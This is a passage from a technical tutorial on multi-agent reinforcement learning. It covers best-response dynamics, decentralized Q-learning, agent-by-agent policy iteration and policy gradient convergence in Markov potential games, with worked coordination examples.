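Timing matters even in the left-or-right game. If two mismatched agents always switch to their best responses at the same time, they swap sides forever and earn 0. If only one of them switches, the agents match, the team earns 1, and neither agent can gain by switching.

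### Why one-at-a-time improvement stops

In a game with several states, Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, call a policy a strict best reply if it is a best response to the others' current policies and beats the agent's present policy in at least one state. A strict best reply path is a sequence of joint policies in which one agent at a time switches to a strict best reply. With a shared reward, every such path ends:

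1. The new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state and better in some state, so the sum of the team's values over all states rises.
2. All the agents have the same values, so a gain for the agent that moves is a gain for everyone.
3. Since the sum rises with every move, no joint policy can occur twice.
4. An agent with |A| actions in |S| states has |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies. The number of joint policies is therefore finite, and the path must stop.

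A best-response path stops if and only if it reaches a Nash equilibrium. If some agent's policy is not a best response to the other agents' policies, that agent can continue the path by switching to a deterministic policy that is best from every state at once. At an equilibrium, no agent can improve by switching.

The argument gives no useful limit on the length of the path. Two agents with two actions and two states have 16 joint policies, so the path has at most 15 moves. With ten states, they have more than a million joint policies.

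Without a shared reward, the second step fails. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gives a game in which two agents each pick 1, 2 or 3 and try to minimize their own costs. If both pick 3, each has a cost of 0, and if only one does, each has a cost of 20. Otherwise, agent 1's cost is 10 and agent 2's is 3 if they match, and 5 and 7 if they differ. Agent 1 therefore wants to differ and agent 2 wants to match, so when they revise in turn they cycle forever through the four combinations of 1 and 2. Both would do better at (3, 3), but an agent that switches to 3 alone raises its cost to 20. The agents agree on the best outcome, but that is not enough to end the cycle because they disagree on which moves are improvements.

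Arslan and Yüksel call a game weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, at least one strict best reply path leads to a deterministic equilibrium. The definition allows cycles of strict best replies as long as some such path leads out of them to an equilibrium. Shared-reward games have no such cycles, so they satisfy the definition.

Weak acyclicity does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the climbing game, if agent 1 initially plays a and agent 2 plays b, the team ends with a payoff of 7 when agent 1 moves first and 11 when agent 2 does.

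### Inertia instead of turns

Agents that revise their policies in turn must agree on whose turn it is. Inertia removes the need for that agreement. In every round, each agent that is not playing a best response independently keeps its policy with probability x and otherwise switches to a best response.

In the left-or-right game, two mismatched agents end up matching if exactly one of them switches. The probability of this is

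x(1 − x) + (1 − x)x = 2x(1 − x)

which is one half when x is one half, so the agents need two rounds on average. With x = 0.9 or x = 0.1 the probability is 0.18 and the average is 5.6 rounds. With x = 0 they swap sides for ever, and with x = 1 nobody moves. At x = ½ the chance that they are still mismatched after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Once they match, both are playing best responses, so neither switches again.

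The same reasoning covers every weakly acyclic game. A path leads from any joint policy to an equilibrium, and in each round there is some chance that only the next agent on that path moves. If no joint policy is more than L moves from an equilibrium, the team has at least a fixed probability p > 0 of reaching one in every L rounds. It therefore reaches an equilibrium eventually with probability 1, and it never leaves. Arslan and Yüksel take this process from H. Peyton Young's work on learning in games.

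The p in the proof can be tiny. Yongacoglu and colleagues use a lower bound that is 1/16 for the left-or-right game at x = ½, where the true value is ½. For two agents with two actions and ten states, the same formula gives about one in four million for a single move. The proof therefore shows that the agents will reach an equilibrium, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how long they will take.

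### Bertsekas's agent-by-agent policy iteration

When the transition rule and the reward are known, a planner can take the turns on the agents' behalf. Standard policy iteration alternates between two phases. The planner calculates the value of the current joint policy, and then, in every state, replaces its joint action with the one that has the highest Q-value. The second phase compares every joint action. Dimitri Bertsekas's version, from *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), changes only that phase:

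1. Calculate Q^π for the current joint policy π.
2. In each state, choose agent 1's action with the highest Q^π, with all the other agents at their current actions.
3. Choose agent 2's action in the same way, with agent 1 at its new action and the rest at their old ones. Continue through the remaining agents.
4. Take the result as the new joint policy and start again. The order of the agents may differ from one round to the next.

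With m agents and s actions each, a round in which every agent revises once takes s × m comparisons per state, instead of the sᵐ needed to compare all joint actions. For five agents with four actions each, that is 20 instead of 1,024, and for ten agents it is 40 instead of more than a million. In the left-or-right game it saves nothing, since 2 × 2 and 2² are both 4. It also doesn't reduce the number of states, which often grows with the number of agents.

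The new joint policy is never worse than the old one. Each agent could keep its old action, so Q^π cannot fall as the planner goes through the agents. The new joint action is then worth at least V^π(s) in every state, which implies that the new policy's long-run value is also at least V^π(s) in every state. If agents keep their old actions in a tie, every change is a strict improvement. The procedure stops when no agent can gain in any state by changing its action once, which is the one-step equilibrium check from the left-or-right case.

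Bertsekas calls the resulting policy agent-by-agent optimal, which is another name for a Nash equilibrium. Despite the name, such a policy may be far below the optimum, because improving it may require several agents to change their policies at once.

Bertsekas (2020), in *Multiagent value iteration algorithms in dynamic programming and reinforcement learning*, describes an extreme case in which the agents' choices must add up to 1. For instance, two valves may each be shut, half open or fully open, and their settings must sum to one full valve. If the second valve is half open, the first must be too. Neither agent can change its setting alone, so every permitted joint policy is agent-by-agent optimal, including the worst one. Dividing a decision among agents can thus create poor end points that would not exist if a single agent made the whole decision.

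Bertsekas also extends the method to value iteration, in which the planner updates the value estimates after each agent's choice without fully evaluating any policy. The convergence proof assumes that no two joint policies have the same values in every state. The left-or-right game breaks this assumption, since both matches are worth 1. The method still works there because the first agent to choose joins the other. Bertsekas has no example of the method failing without the assumption, but suspects that the assumption is hard to remove.

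Revising policies in turn can achieve more if the agents also act in turn and see some of each other's choices, as in Ding and colleagues' game in which agents 2 and 3 copy the agent before them. Suppose Q^π is a sum of terms that each involve at most two agents, and every agent responds optimally to every combination of actions it might see. Ding and colleagues prove that the joint policy is then optimal if each agent sees the choices of all earlier agents who share a term with it or with any later agent. In the three-agent game, agents 1 and 2 share a term and so do agents 2 and 3, so the chain of copying meets the condition. When agent 2 chooses last and sees both other agents' choices, the condition also requires agent 3 to see agent 1's choice, because agent 1 shares a term with agent 2. Agent 3 doesn't see it, which explains why the team could stay at 1.2.

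### Learning a best response in phases

Arslan and Yüksel's decentralised Q-learning is for agents that know neither the transition rule nor one another's policies. The method divides time into long phases. In each phase, every agent does the following:

1. It keeps one deterministic policy throughout, except that with probability ε it picks a random action.
2. It runs ordinary Q-learning on the state, its own action and its own reward. The learning rates start afresh in each phase.
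3. At the end of the phase, it lists the policies whose actions are within a tolerance δ of the highest Q-value in every state.
4. If its current policy is on the list, it keeps it. Otherwise it keeps it with probability x, as under inertia, and switches to a random policy on the list with probability 1 − x.
5. It resets its Q-values and begins the next phase.

Since no agent changes policy during a phase, each faces an ordinary MDP, and Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem applies. If the phases are long enough, the agents' lists are almost always right, and their switches follow the best-response process with inertia. An agent needn't know that the others exist. All agents must begin and end each phase together, although a later analysis covers unsynchronised agents.

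The guarantee has two main conditions. First, some sequence of joint actions must be able to take the team from any state to any other, so a task like the corridor, which ends at the exit, has to restart. Second, the tolerance δ and the exploration rate ε must be small enough for the game, which can be a severe restriction. In the penalty game with k = −100, the smallest gap between an agent's values against a fixed partner is 2, so we might set δ to 1. The proof then requires that the partner's exploration change no Q-value by more than ½. The value of c against a partner playing a shifts by 70ε, so ε must be below 1/140, or 0.7%. The optimum remains a best response until ε reaches about 25%, so the condition is much stricter than necessary here.

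If the phases are long enough, the agents are at a deterministic equilibrium in each late phase with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the agents settle on one equilibrium with probability 1.

Arslan and Yüksel tested phase lengths on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets a higher reward by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It is not a shared-reward game, but it is weakly acyclic with the payoffs they used. Over 1,000 policy updates, the agents were at an equilibrium 26% of the time with phases of 10 steps, 93% with 100 steps and 99% with 1,000. Even with 1,000 steps per phase, they matched the exact best-response process, run alongside from the same starting policies, only 69% of the time. At that length, errors in the estimates therefore often changed the path but seldom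 kept the agents from reaching an equilibrium.

A best-response path stops at any equilibrium it reaches, even one that is bad for the team. Yongacoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-state game in which both agents receive −a if both choose the first action, a if both choose the second, and −(a + 1) if they differ. Both matches are equilibria. With discount factor γ, their total discounted rewards differ by 2a/(1 − γ), which is 100 when a = 5 and γ = 0.9 and grows without limit as a increases.

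### Soft updates and which equilibrium wins

In decentralised Q-learning, an agent that switches policies does so all at once. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, make the change gradual. Each agent keeps one table of Q-values to act on and learns another during each phase. At the end of the phase, it either leaves the acting values unchanged, with the inertia probability, or moves them a fraction α of the way towards the learned ones. Its behaviour changes only when an update changes the ranking of its actions.

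Martucci and colleagues also use Expected SARSA instead of ordinary Q-learning. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, while Expected SARSA averages over the actions the agent will actually take there, including exploratory ones. The learned values are therefore correct for an agent that never stops exploring, and the proof works for every exploration rate ε between 0 and 1. In weakly acyclic games, given long enough phases, the agents reach an ε-greedy equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best among policies that explore at rate ε, given that the others also explore at that rate.

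This removes the small-ε condition, but the end point now depends on ε. In the penalty game with k = −100, neither optimal joint action is an epsilon-greedy equilibrium once ε passes about 25%. Only (b, b) remains, so learners covered by this theorem would reliably reach the worst of the game's three deterministic equilibria.

#### A race between two preferences

The learning rate α affects the outcome even when the set of equilibria stays the same. Consider the mismatched agents in the left-or-right game, with no inertia and, for simplicity, no exploration. Agent 1 goes left and values it 0.2 above right, while agent 2 goes right and values it 0.8 above left. Each is learning that the other direction is better by 1. With α = 0.1, agent 1's preference for left falls from 0.2 to 0.08 and then to −0.03, so it switches after two updates. Agent 2's preference for right is still 0.46, so it keeps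 going right. The agents now match, and agent 2's preference for right grows again. With α = 1, both agents switch at once and keep swapping sides forever. Inertia still matters if their preferences are so close in strength that they would switch in the same update.

Now suppose the reward is 2 when both agents go right and 1 when both go left. Agent 1, on the left, is learning that right is better by 2, while agent 2, on the right, is learning that left is better by 1, so agent 1 changes its preference faster. If the agents' initial preferences are spread evenly over the same range and α is very small, agent 1 switches first in three cases out of four, and the team ends at the better equilibrium. If the agents instead make full switches with equal inertia, agent 1 switches first only half the time.

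Martucci and colleagues derive this kind of result for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players remember whether both cooperated in the previous round. Over a range of discount factors and exploration rates, that game has two epsilon-greedy equilibria, one in which both players always defect and one in which both cooperate after a round in which both cooperated. With full switches and random initial policies, the players reach the cooperative equilibrium a quarter of the time and the defecting one three quarters of the time. With soft updates, the cooperative share can lie between 1/16 and 3/4. Whether it rises or falls depends on the gaps between the Q-values, as in the two-payoff example above, so slower updates may make either equilibrium more likely.

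Those bounds apply to a game in which the players' interests conflict. The two-payoff calculation suggests that slow updates favour the better equilibrium when all mismatches give the same reward. This need not hold when mismatches carry different penalties, as they do in the climbing game.

### Optimal adaptive learning

*Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) gave the first algorithm that reaches an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any shared-reward Markov game. The algorithm changes the payoffs that the agents respond to, so that they no longer settle on a suboptimal equilibrium.

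Their example has three agents with three actions each. The team gets 10 if all three choose the same action, 5 if all three choose differently, and −20 if exactly two agree. The three ways for all to agree are optimal. The six ways for all to differ are also equilibria, because any agent that changes its action alone creates a pair and lowers the team's reward from 5 to −20.

In each state, Wang and Sandholm's agents replace the state game with a virtual game that gives a reward of 1 for every optimal joint action and 0 for any other. Suppose there are three agents, and the optimal joint actions are those in which all three choose the same action. If they all choose different actions, the reward is 0, and no agent can raise it by changing its action alone. Every action is therefore a best response, so an agent choosing among its best responses at random may match another agent. The third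 agent's best response is then to choose the same action as the other two, which gives a reward of 1. With n agents, some path of at most n such moves leads from any joint action to an optimal one.

#### Coordinating in the virtual game

To follow such paths without taking turns, the agents use a modified form of Young's adaptive play. Each agent remembers the last m joint actions in the state, draws k of them at random, and plays a best response to that sample. Because the agents draw different samples, they don't all switch at the same time. Inertia has the same effect in other algorithms. For n agents, the proof requires m to be at least k(n + 2), so three agents that each sample five joint actions must remember at least 25.

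Ties can still lead agents away from an optimal joint action. Suppose every joint action in the left-or-right game is optimal except right-right. When both agents go left, either could switch to right without losing reward, but if both switch in the same round they get 0. Wang and Sandholm therefore have an agent repeat its own action from the most recent optimal play if the other agents' joint action was the same in every sampled play, that joint action is part of some optimal joint action, and at least one sampled play was optimal.

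#### Learning which joint actions are optimal

The agents must also learn Q* while they play. Each agent estimates the rewards and transitions by counting, and calculates Q-values for all joint actions from these estimates. With noisy rewards, tied joint actions will almost never have exactly equal estimates, which would defeat the ordering convention from the left-or-right case. The agents therefore treat a joint action as optimal if its estimate is within a tolerance of the best one. The tolerance must shrink to zero to exclude worse joint actions, but more slowly than the errors in the estimates, so that tied joint actions are not left out. Every agent's virtual game is then correct from some point on.

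The agents converge to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 if they try every joint action in every state infinitely often while their exploration decays to zero. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and no agent can tell when its virtual game has become correct.

Each agent must observe the state, its own reward and the actions of all the other agents. It must also store an estimate for every joint action, which brings back the exponential growth that Bertsekas's method avoids.

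### Optimal policies without seeing the others' actions

Yongacoglu and colleagues later obtained a similar guarantee for independent learners that see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. Their algorithm keeps the phases of decentralised Q-learning and gives each agent a standard for judging its results.

At the end of a phase, an agent adds up the estimated values of its current policy over all states. With a shared reward, a joint policy gives the highest total exactly when it is optimal. The agent compares its total with the best one from the last W phases, minus a small tolerance. If the total meets this standard, the agent behaves as in decentralised Q-learning, except that with a very small probability it tries a random policy. If the total falls short, it tries random policies much more often. The team therefore leaves poor joint policies quickly and good ones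 rarely. In the climbing game, for example, a team that has seen 11 will treat 7 as falling short until the 11 is no longer among the last W phases.

The standard uses only recent phases because the totals are noisy. If an agent remembered its best total forever, one lucky overestimate could leave it permanently dissatisfied. The drawback is that a team that has spent W phases at a poor equilibrium will come to accept it. The satisfied agents' rare experiments are meant to help the team leave that equilibrium.

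The guarantee is slightly weaker than Wang and Sandholm's. With suitable settings, the team is at an optimal joint policy with probability as close to 1 as desired in every sufficiently late phase, but it keeps experimenting and so never settles permanently. Yongacoglu and colleagues also prove convergence with probability 1 for agents whose standard is fixed from the start, provided that the standard lies between the optimal total and every other total. Choosing such a standard requires knowing roughly how well the team could do. If the standard is too low, the agents may stop at a poor joint policy.

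They tested both versions on a game with two agents, two actions and two states, one cheap and one expensive. The agents move to the cheap state, with probability 0.95, if both choose the action that matches the current state. Only one of the 16 joint policies is optimal, and three others are worse equilibria. The table gives the share of phases that the agents spent at the optimal one, depending on how often satisfied agents experimented:

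| Standard | When dissatisfied | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recent phase | Mostly best responses | 63.8% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| Best recent phase | Always a random policy | 43.2% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| Fixed in advance | Mostly best responses | 64.8% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Fixed in advance | Sometimes a random policy | 24.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 91.4% |

These results come from a very small game with long phases of 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The bound in the proof is also much lower than the simulated result. For the first row at 0.1%, it guarantees that the agents spend at least about 24% of their time at the optimum, while in the simulation they spent 97.2%.

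The bound is weak because the proof relies on all the agents trying their parts of an optimal joint policy in the same phase by chance. With 16 joint policies, this happens soon. Two agents with four actions and ten states have about a million deterministic policies each, so a pair of random draws would match a particular joint policy about once in a trillion tries. Best responses can shorten the search, since the agents only need to reach a joint policy from which a best-response path leads to the optimum. Neither the proof nor the experiment shows how much shorter the search would be in a game of that size.

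## Two agents following the gradient: local optima and Markov potential games

Most of the agents in the last case switched outright from one policy to another. In policy gradient methods such as MAPPO, each agent instead stores its action probabilities and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest, given its partners' current policies. Two agents that do this can end at the worse of two equilibria even in a game with one state and two actions. This game is simple enough that we can calculate exactly which starting probabilities lead there.

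### A landscape with two peaks

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, use a game with the same payoffs as the two-payoff example in the last case:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 1 |

The state never changes and both agents see it. If agents 1 and 2 choose a with probabilities p and q, the team's expected reward is

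J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

Agent 1 controls only p and agent 2 only q. The derivative of J is 3q − 1 with respect to p and 3p − 1 with respect to q. Each agent therefore moves towards a if its partner chooses a more than a third of the time, and towards b if less often.

The game has three equilibria. Both agents can choose a, for a reward of 2, or both can choose b, for a reward of 1. They can also each choose a independently with probability 1/3, for an expected reward of 2/3.

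At the equilibrium where both agents choose b, an agent that tries a with probability p lowers the expected reward by p. Moving to a together raises the reward only if both agents make a large change. If each chooses a with probability x, the expected reward is 1 − 2x + 3x², which exceeds 1 only when x is above 2/3. Small steps from this equilibrium lower the reward, so it is a local optimum.

### Which starting points lead to which equilibrium

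Suppose the steps are so small that p and q change continuously, and that each stops when it reaches 0 or 1. This is called projected gradient flow. Away from the edges, p changes at the rate 3q − 1 and q at the rate 3p − 1. Adding and subtracting these rates gives

- rate of change of p + q: 3(p + q − 2/3)
- rate of change of p − q: −3(p − q)

The agents' probabilities become more alike, while their sum moves away from 2/3 faster and faster. If the sum starts below 2/3, both probabilities fall to 0 and the team ends with a reward of 1. If it starts above 2/3, both rise to 1 and the team gets 2. Keeping the probabilities between 0 and 1 doesn't change these outcomes. For example, when the sum is below 2/3, p can stay at 0 only while q is under 1/3, and q is then falling.

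The starting points below the line form a triangle with two sides of length 2/3, so they cover 2/9 of the square, or about 22%. If the agents start exactly on the line, they approach the mixed equilibrium at (1/3, 1/3), but any small disturbance off the line sends them to one of the other two equilibria.

A higher starting reward doesn't guarantee a better result. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the reward is 0.55 and p + q is 0.6. Agent 1 at first moves towards a while agent 2 moves towards b. By the time q falls to 1/3, p has risen only to 0.17. Agent 1 then turns back, and both agents end at b. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, the reward is only 0.48, but p + q is 0.7 and the agents end at the optimum.

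The size of the triangle depends on the payoffs. If choosing a together had a payoff of 10 instead of 2, the line would be at p + q = 2/11 and the triangle would cover less than 2% of the square. In the climbing game restricted to actions a and b, a mismatch has a payoff of -30. The line is then at p + q = 0.95, and 45% of starting points lead to the worse equilibrium.

This share is always below half in a shared-reward game with two agents and two actions, because the line always lies below p + q = 1. This holds for the same reason that the better equilibrium is risk-dominant in such games. Agents that start by choosing uniformly at random therefore reach the optimum. With a third action they may fail to, as the MAPPO learners did in the full climbing game.

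With larger steps, the agents can also fail to settle. If they start at p = 0 and q = 1 and each adds its full rate of change to its probability at every step, they swap sides forever, like the agents who switched simultaneously in the left-or-right game. The convergence results below therefore limit the step size.

### Why a single controller has no trap

A single controller assigns a probability to each of the four joint actions. If x_aa and x_bb are the probabilities of the two matches, its expected reward is

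J = 2x_aa + x_bb

This is linear, so the controller gains by moving any amount of probability from any other joint action to (a, a). If both agents start out choosing b, the controller can switch to (a, a) 10% of the time and keep (b, b) the other 90%, which earns 1.1 on average. Two separate agents that each choose a 10% of the time mismatch 18% of the time and earn 0.83.

As in the cart example, separate random choices cannot produce the controller's mixture, so the straight slope between the two matches becomes a valley. Zhang, Shi and colleagues point out that the game satisfies ergodicity, a condition under which policy gradients have no suboptimal stopping points for a single agent. Roughly, ergodicity means that the team keeps returning to every state whatever its policy. This game satisfies it trivially because it has only one state.

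### Markov potential games

With a shared reward, both agents are climbing the same landscape. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, study a larger class of games in which this is still true, even though the agents may have different rewards. A game is a Markov potential game if there is a single function Φ of the state and the joint policy, called the potential, such that

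Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every starting state, every agent i, and all policies πᵢ, π′ᵢ and π₋ᵢ. Here Vᵢ is agent i's own value. Whenever one agent changes its policy alone, its value changes by exactly as much as the potential does.

Every shared-reward game is a Markov potential game. All the agents have the same value V, so setting Φ = V makes the two sides of the equation identical.

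Suppose agent 1 in the two-action game also receives a private bonus of 3 whenever agent 2 chooses b. Agent 1 can't influence this bonus, so it still moves p at the rate 3q − 1, and J is still a potential. The agents therefore end at the same points as before. The potential is still highest when both choose a, but the agents then receive 4 in total, compared with 5 when both choose b. In a general potential game, maximizing the potential need not maximize the team's total reward, as it does by definition when the reward is shared.

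A game with several states may not be a Markov potential game even if every state is a potential game on its own, because the agents' actions also influence which state comes next. Leonardos and colleagues construct examples. Shared-reward games are always Markov potential games, since all agents have the same value however the states are connected.

### Why a stopping point is an equilibrium

Projected gradient ascent stops at a stationary point, where no agent can raise its value, to first order, by shifting its own probabilities. In general, a better policy may still exist further away. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, however large the change, if the agents see the full state and visit every state with positive probability.

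The proof depends on the formula for the slope. If agent i's policy is a table of probabilities πᵢ(aᵢ | s), then raising one entry changes its value at the rate

d(s) Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the team spends in state s, and Q̄ᵢ is the Q-value averaged over the other agents' actions, as in the one-step equilibrium check. Suppose agent i sometimes uses an action in s that doesn't have the highest Q̄ᵢ. If d(s) is positive, the agent can gain by moving probability from that action to a better one, so the joint policy isn't a stationary point. If d(s) is positive in every state, every agent at a stationary point therefore uses only its best actions in every state. The joint policy then passes the one-step check, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

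Boutilier's game with a safe and a risky branch shows why the team must visit every state. Suppose agent 1 always goes safe, and in the matching state it would choose b while agent 2 would choose a. Going risky would then lead to the penalty of −100, so agent 1 has no reason to change its action at the start state. The team never reaches the matching state, so d is 0 there, which makes the slope zero for every action. The agents are at a stationary point, yet agent 1 could raise the value from 6.3 to 9 by both going risky and choosing a. If episodes sometimes began in the matching state, agent 1's slope would lead it to a.

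The result also holds approximately. For any joint policy, if agent i changes its policy alone, it gains at most C times the largest gain that its slope predicts. This inequality is called gradient domination. The factor C compares how often the team visits each state before and after the change. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, note that C is at most 1/((1 − γ) min ρ(s)), where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. With γ = 0.99 and 100 equally likely starting states, this bound is 10,000, so an agent's slope may have to be tiny for the inequality to give a useful limit on its Nash gap.

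#### Why it need not be the optimum

For a single agent, the inequality compares the current policy with every other policy, so a stationary point is the global optimum. With several agents, it compares the current joint policy only with those that differ in one agent's policy. It doesn't cover changes that two agents make together, and the team needs such a change when both agents are choosing b.

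All three equilibria of the two-action game satisfy the condition. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that a strict equilibrium, where any agent does strictly worse by changing its policy alone, is a local maximum of the potential. An equilibrium where every agent gives every action a positive probability is a saddle point. In the example, the two matches are local maxima and the point (1/3, 1/3) is a saddle.

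Agents that start close enough to a strict equilibrium, whether good or poor, reach it in a finite number of steps. The neighbourhood that the proof guarantees is much smaller than the true one. If we halve the payoffs in the example to fit the theorem's range of 0 to 1 and set γ = 0, the theorem covers agents that start near b, choosing a at most about 0.4% of the time. They actually return to b whenever they start with a probability of choosing a below 1/3.

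### How fast independent agents converge

Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents in a Markov potential game reach an approximate equilibrium if all of them run projected gradient ascent separately and at the same time. The argument has four steps:

1. Agent i's value equals the potential plus a term that doesn't depend on its own policy. Its slope is therefore also the slope of the potential, and the agents' separate updates together amount to one gradient ascent on Φ.
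2. The potential is smooth. If the steps are small enough, each update raises it by an amount at least proportional to the square of the distance the joint policy moves.
3. The potential has an upper limit, so the agents cannot keep making large moves. After T updates, at least one move must have been no longer than a constant times 1/√T.
4. A short move means that the slopes are small, and gradient domination turns small slopes into a small Nash gap.

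The agents therefore need a number of updates proportional to 1/ε² to reach a Nash gap of at most ε, so halving the gap takes four times as many updates. The first step of this argument fails in general games, where the agents' slopes needn't be slopes of a single function and the agents may cycle.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* independently derives the same rate and shows that the bound grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, not the product. The number of comparisons in Bertsekas's agent-by-agent method also grows with this sum.

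One weakness of the plain update is that the slope in each state is proportional to d(s), so the agents learn slowly in states they seldom visit. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, drop that factor and move each agent's probabilities in the direction of Q̄ᵢ itself. With N agents that have A actions each and share a reward, a step size of (1 − γ)/(2NA) is small enough, and the number of updates is proportional to

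κAN / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where κ measures how unevenly different policies visit the states. The number of states does not appear explicitly.

These counts assume that each agent knows its exact slope. Agents that estimate it from play need many more samples, and the following table compares how the requirements grow as ε shrinks:

| Result | Updates with exact slopes | Samples | How the agents obtain samples |
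|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | Their own play, with forced exploration |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | Their own play |
| Ding, Wei and colleagues | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁵ | Their own play |
| Barakat and colleagues | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | A simulator that can start from any state |
| Barakat and colleagues | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁵ | Their own play |

Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 64 if it scales as 1/ε⁶, and by 16 if it scales as 1/ε⁴. The result from Ding, Wei and colleagues also covers very large state spaces, provided that each agent's averaged Q-values are linear in known features.

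Most of these theorems bound the average Nash gap over the whole run. Some joint policy in the run must therefore be close to an equilibrium, but it may not be the last one, and its reward may be low. In the example, agents that pass near the saddle, at p = q = 0.34, have a Nash gap of only 0.013, but their reward is 0.667, which is lower than at either match.

Ding, Wei and colleagues also prove that when two agents share a reward and use a modified update that takes two gradient steps at a time, the last joint policy converges, though they give no rate. The same update converges in two-player zero-sum games, so the players don't need to know which kind of game they are in.

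### Natural policy gradient

Ordinary gradient methods can become very slow when an agent's policy is close to deterministic. Natural policy gradient rescales the update to avoid this. In every state, each agent multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηA/(1 − γ)), then normalizes the probabilities so they add up to 1. Here A is the action's advantage, averaged over the other agents' actions, and η is the step size.

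Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, prove that the joint policy itself converges to a Nash equilibrium when every agent uses this update with a small constant step size. Much of the proof shows that the potential never falls. This alone doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, because an action with probability 0 keeps probability 0 under multiplication, so every deterministic joint policy is a fixed point, even a mismatch. The agents must therefore start with positive probabilities for all their actions. If they then converged to a joint policy that is not an equilibrium, some agent would have a better action whose probability tended to 0. But near that joint policy the update would raise the action's probability at every step, a contradiction.

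Despite the paper's title, the theorem needs two further conditions. The fixed points must be isolated from one another, which rules out many games with ties. In the two-step game used to test QMIX, for instance, one table pays 7 whatever the agents do, so every policy in that state is a fixed point. The step size must also be below

(1 − γ)³ / (27 n² A² M)

for n agents with at most A actions each, where M is at least 1 and again compares how often different policies visit each state. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

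The method also changes which equilibrium the agents reach. In the two-action game with very small steps, natural gradient agents end at the worse equilibrium if

p + q + √(pq) < 1

This region covers about 26% of the square, compared with 22% for ordinary gradients. For agents that start at p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.945, so both end up choosing b. Ordinary gradient agents starting there reach the optimum.

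### The distancing and congestion experiments

Fox and colleagues compared the two methods on a distancing game that Leonardos and colleagues introduced. Eight agents each choose one of four facilities. An agent's reward is the number of agents at its facility times a weight that differs between facilities, so crowding raises rewards. But if more than four agents choose the same facility, the game moves to a "spread" state in which every reward is lower by a large constant. The game returns to the original state only when exactly two agents choose each facility, which would happen about 4% of the time if they chose at random.

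The experiment used ten runs of each method, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.0001. Natural gradient agents converged faster on average and in almost every run.

The difference was much larger in a congestion game. Four agents travel from a start point through two layers of two points each to a destination. At each step an agent chooses an edge, and its reward is inversely proportional to the number of agents on that edge. The state consists of the positions of all four agents. Ordinary gradient agents took about 2,000 updates to converge and natural gradient agents about 50. With five or more agents, the ordinary method had not converged after 3,000 updates, while the natural method needed fewer than 100 even with eight.

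These experiments used a step size of 0.0001. For eight agents with four actions and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows at most 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is more than two million times smaller. The natural method therefore worked at a step size the proof does not cover. The experiments measured only how far each run was from its own final policy, so they show how quickly the agents settled but not how good the equilibrium was.

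The congestion game is also not an exact potential game, although Fox and colleagues treat it as one. Their potential, which adds 1 + ½ + … + 1/l for every edge with l agents, is correct for a single step. For example, when an agent moves from an edge with three agents to an edge with one, its reward and the potential both change by ½ − ⅓. Over several steps, however, the other agents can choose their edges according to where that agent has gone. With three or more agents, its move can then change how much the others crowd one another, which affects the potential but not its own reward, so the game doesn't meet the exact definition.

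### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

#### Approximate potential games

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) covers games in which the change in a potential function matches each agent's gain from changing policy to within an error α. Shared-reward games have α = 0, and earlier work classed Markov congestion games as α-potential games. Each agent observes only the state and the cost of its own action.

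Etesami bounds the average Nash gap with high probability, where many earlier results bound it only in expectation. If the agents keep their policies fixed while they collect samples, the bound has a term that shrinks as T^(−1/4). If they update after every step of one continuing run, that term shrinks as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. Both bounds also contain terms that don't shrink as T grows, which depend on α, on bias in the agents' estimates and on how strongly one agent's action can affect the next state. Neither bound contains the factor that compares how often different policies visit each state, which can be very large in the earlier results.

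#### Games that change with the policies

In *performative* games, the rewards and transitions themselves depend on the policies that the agents deploy. An AI assistant, for example, may change its users' preferences. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, define a performatively stable equilibrium as a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing alone, if the game stays as the current policies have made it. Since a real change of policy would also change the game, this is only an approximate Nash equilibrium. The error is at most

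(ω_r + γ ω_p √S / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

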